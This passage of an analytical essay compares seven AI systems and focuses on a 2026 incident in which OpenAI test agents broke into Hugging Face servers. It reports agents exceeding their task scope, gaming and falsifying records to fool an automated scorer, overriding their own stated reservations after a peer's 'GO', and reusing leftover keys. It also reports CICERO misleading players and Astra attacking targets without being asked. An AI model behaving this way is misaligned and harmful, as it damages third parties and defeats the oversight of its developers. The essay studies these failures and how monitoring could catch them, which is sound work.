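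The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before the company knew whose agents they were. It reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal data but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and data. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, after an alert about agents breaking into its own systems.

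### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution, so there was no answer to steal. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, adds that tricking the scorer was the most common reason for joining in the agents' written reasoning. Others joined to find solutions or to get useful equipment and passwords.

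OpenAI still calls looking up solutions a main reason for the attacks. But it also reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. Both explanations can be partly right, since agents that began by looking for answers could later have worried about how someone would check those answers.

The evidence for the motive is good, but the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyze the transcripts. They had only six days at OpenAI, too little time to read the transcripts themselves, which often ran to millions of tokens. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that their account may be too charitable.

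One agent's later behavior gives evidence about its intent that doesn't depend on its stated reasons. The agent had coordinated much of the cheating and hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intent, we would expect this if breaking in was only a means to a better score. But the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have used up its budget.

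The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one that wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." It paused, but continued after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. When agents falsified records, they were nearly always trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

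Nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted the breach to happen. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### The seven systems side by side

In this table, "not tested" means that nobody compared the system with the people who built it.

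| System | Surpasses its makers | Unforeseen capability | Unwanted capability | Out-of-scope action | Human intent to harm | System's aim | Autonomy | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers program | Yes | Partly: it learned faster than Samuel expected | No | No | No | Win | Within a game | None |
| AlphaZero | Yes | No | No | No | No | Win | Within a game | None |
| Hide-and-seek agents | Not tested | Yes: box surfing | No | Arguably: some left the play area | No | Hide or seek | Within a game | None |
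| CICERO | Not tested | No: Meta had tried to prevent lying | Yes: misleading people | Disputed: the game allows lies | No | Win | Within a game | None outside the game |
| Chess-study models | Not tested | No | No | Yes: tampering | No | Win | Within a game | None |
| Claude in the espionage campaign | In speed | Partly: how soon it worked at scale | No: defenders need it too | Yes for Anthropic, no for the operators | Yes | Finish the jobs | High, with a few human approvals | A handful of intrusions |
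| Agents in the Hugging Face break-in | Not tested | Partly: what they achieved together | No: OpenAI was testing for it | Yes | No | Pass the test | High, for days | Intrusion and copied data |

The two systems that most clearly surpassed their makers are harmless game programs, and the clearest unforeseen capability, box surfing, was also harmless. The hacking skills that led to the real damage were neither unwanted nor entirely surprising. Anthropic argues that the abilities that made Claude useful to spies also make it valuable for defense, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking.

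The last two cases differ in human intent, but the victims suffered much the same harm. A company whose network is breached has to replace its passwords and rebuild its servers whether the intruders are spies or software trying to pass a test. Intent matters more for deciding whom to punish and how to prevent another breach. Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts, but OpenAI had no one to ban and had to change its tests, security and training.

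Out-of-scope action comes closest to matching the harm, but whether an action is out of scope depends on whose authority counts. In the espionage campaign, Claude did what its users asked, which its developer had forbidden. The chess-study models also acted out of scope, but they hurt nobody because they tampered only with a game.

The autonomy column distinguishes the cases poorly. Samuel's program made every move without approval, while human operators approved the main steps of the espionage. Both harmful systems had the skill to break into real networks and a way to reach them. Neither that skill nor that access depends on what the designers expected. Seven cases chosen because they are well known cannot establish a general rule, but they include counterexamples to several simple ones.

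### Which criterion would have given a warning

The game programs posed little danger. None of the criteria would have predicted box surfing, which surprised even the simulation's builders. For CICERO, comparing each promise with the moves it was planning at the time would have been a better guide than its designers' intent.

Earlier systems, such as OpenAI's boat, had behaved much like the models in the chess study. Those models were told to beat a much stronger engine, which left them little chance of winning by honest play. ExploitGym's impossible tasks later put OpenAI's agents in a similar position.

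Capability gave a general warning before the espionage campaign. Anthropic's tests had shown cybersecurity skills doubling in six months, and in June 2025 it had identified an earlier hacker who used Claude under much closer human direction. Intent would have given a more specific warning, but the operators hid theirs. Anthropic noticed them only after the attacks had begun, when the sustained activity set off its detection systems.

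The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in were much more specific, and nearly all were about conduct. OpenAI's technical report gives enough detail to list them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents get forbidden internet access, and around this time an OpenAI team sees an agent doing so |
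| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the software store |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to the message board, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the store, and investigators find that agents had taken control of it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |

An OpenAI team had therefore seen the relevant behavior more than six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not realize that agents had been communicating or what this meant. It also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the system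 was not running on these tests. That estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI made it knowing what to look for.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use could reduce the rate to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. The model's weights, and presumably most of its hacking skill, were the same in both conditions, so a capability test alone would have missed the effect of the set-up.

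### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. But according to the technical report, on July 19 agents running on a different internal model in Astra's family found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store. The episode is weak evidence about Astra because that model's later training, the stage where developers shape much of a model's behavior, was different from Astra's.

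AISI tested Astra directly before its release, in a complete simulation with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against targets outside its task and without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

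The worrying part is Astra's conduct, since a hacking test is bound to find hacking skill in a model like this. But the rise in completed attacks, from 6.3% of runs for Sol to 29.2% for Astra, does not show that Astra was more inclined to attack, because a completed attack requires both an attempt and success. If each model had tried in 40% of runs, Sol would have succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, and the whole difference would come from skill. Counting attempts separately would show how much of the increase came from a greater inclination to attack.

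OpenAI released Astra in September despite rating its cybersecurity capability "Critical", and relied on restrictions to keep most users from its most dangerous skills. It then shelved the planned October public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes this decision to the model's conduct in internal tests, where it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Restricting who may use a model is a reasonable response to a dangerous skill, but it protects much less well against a model that exceeds what an honest user has asked for.
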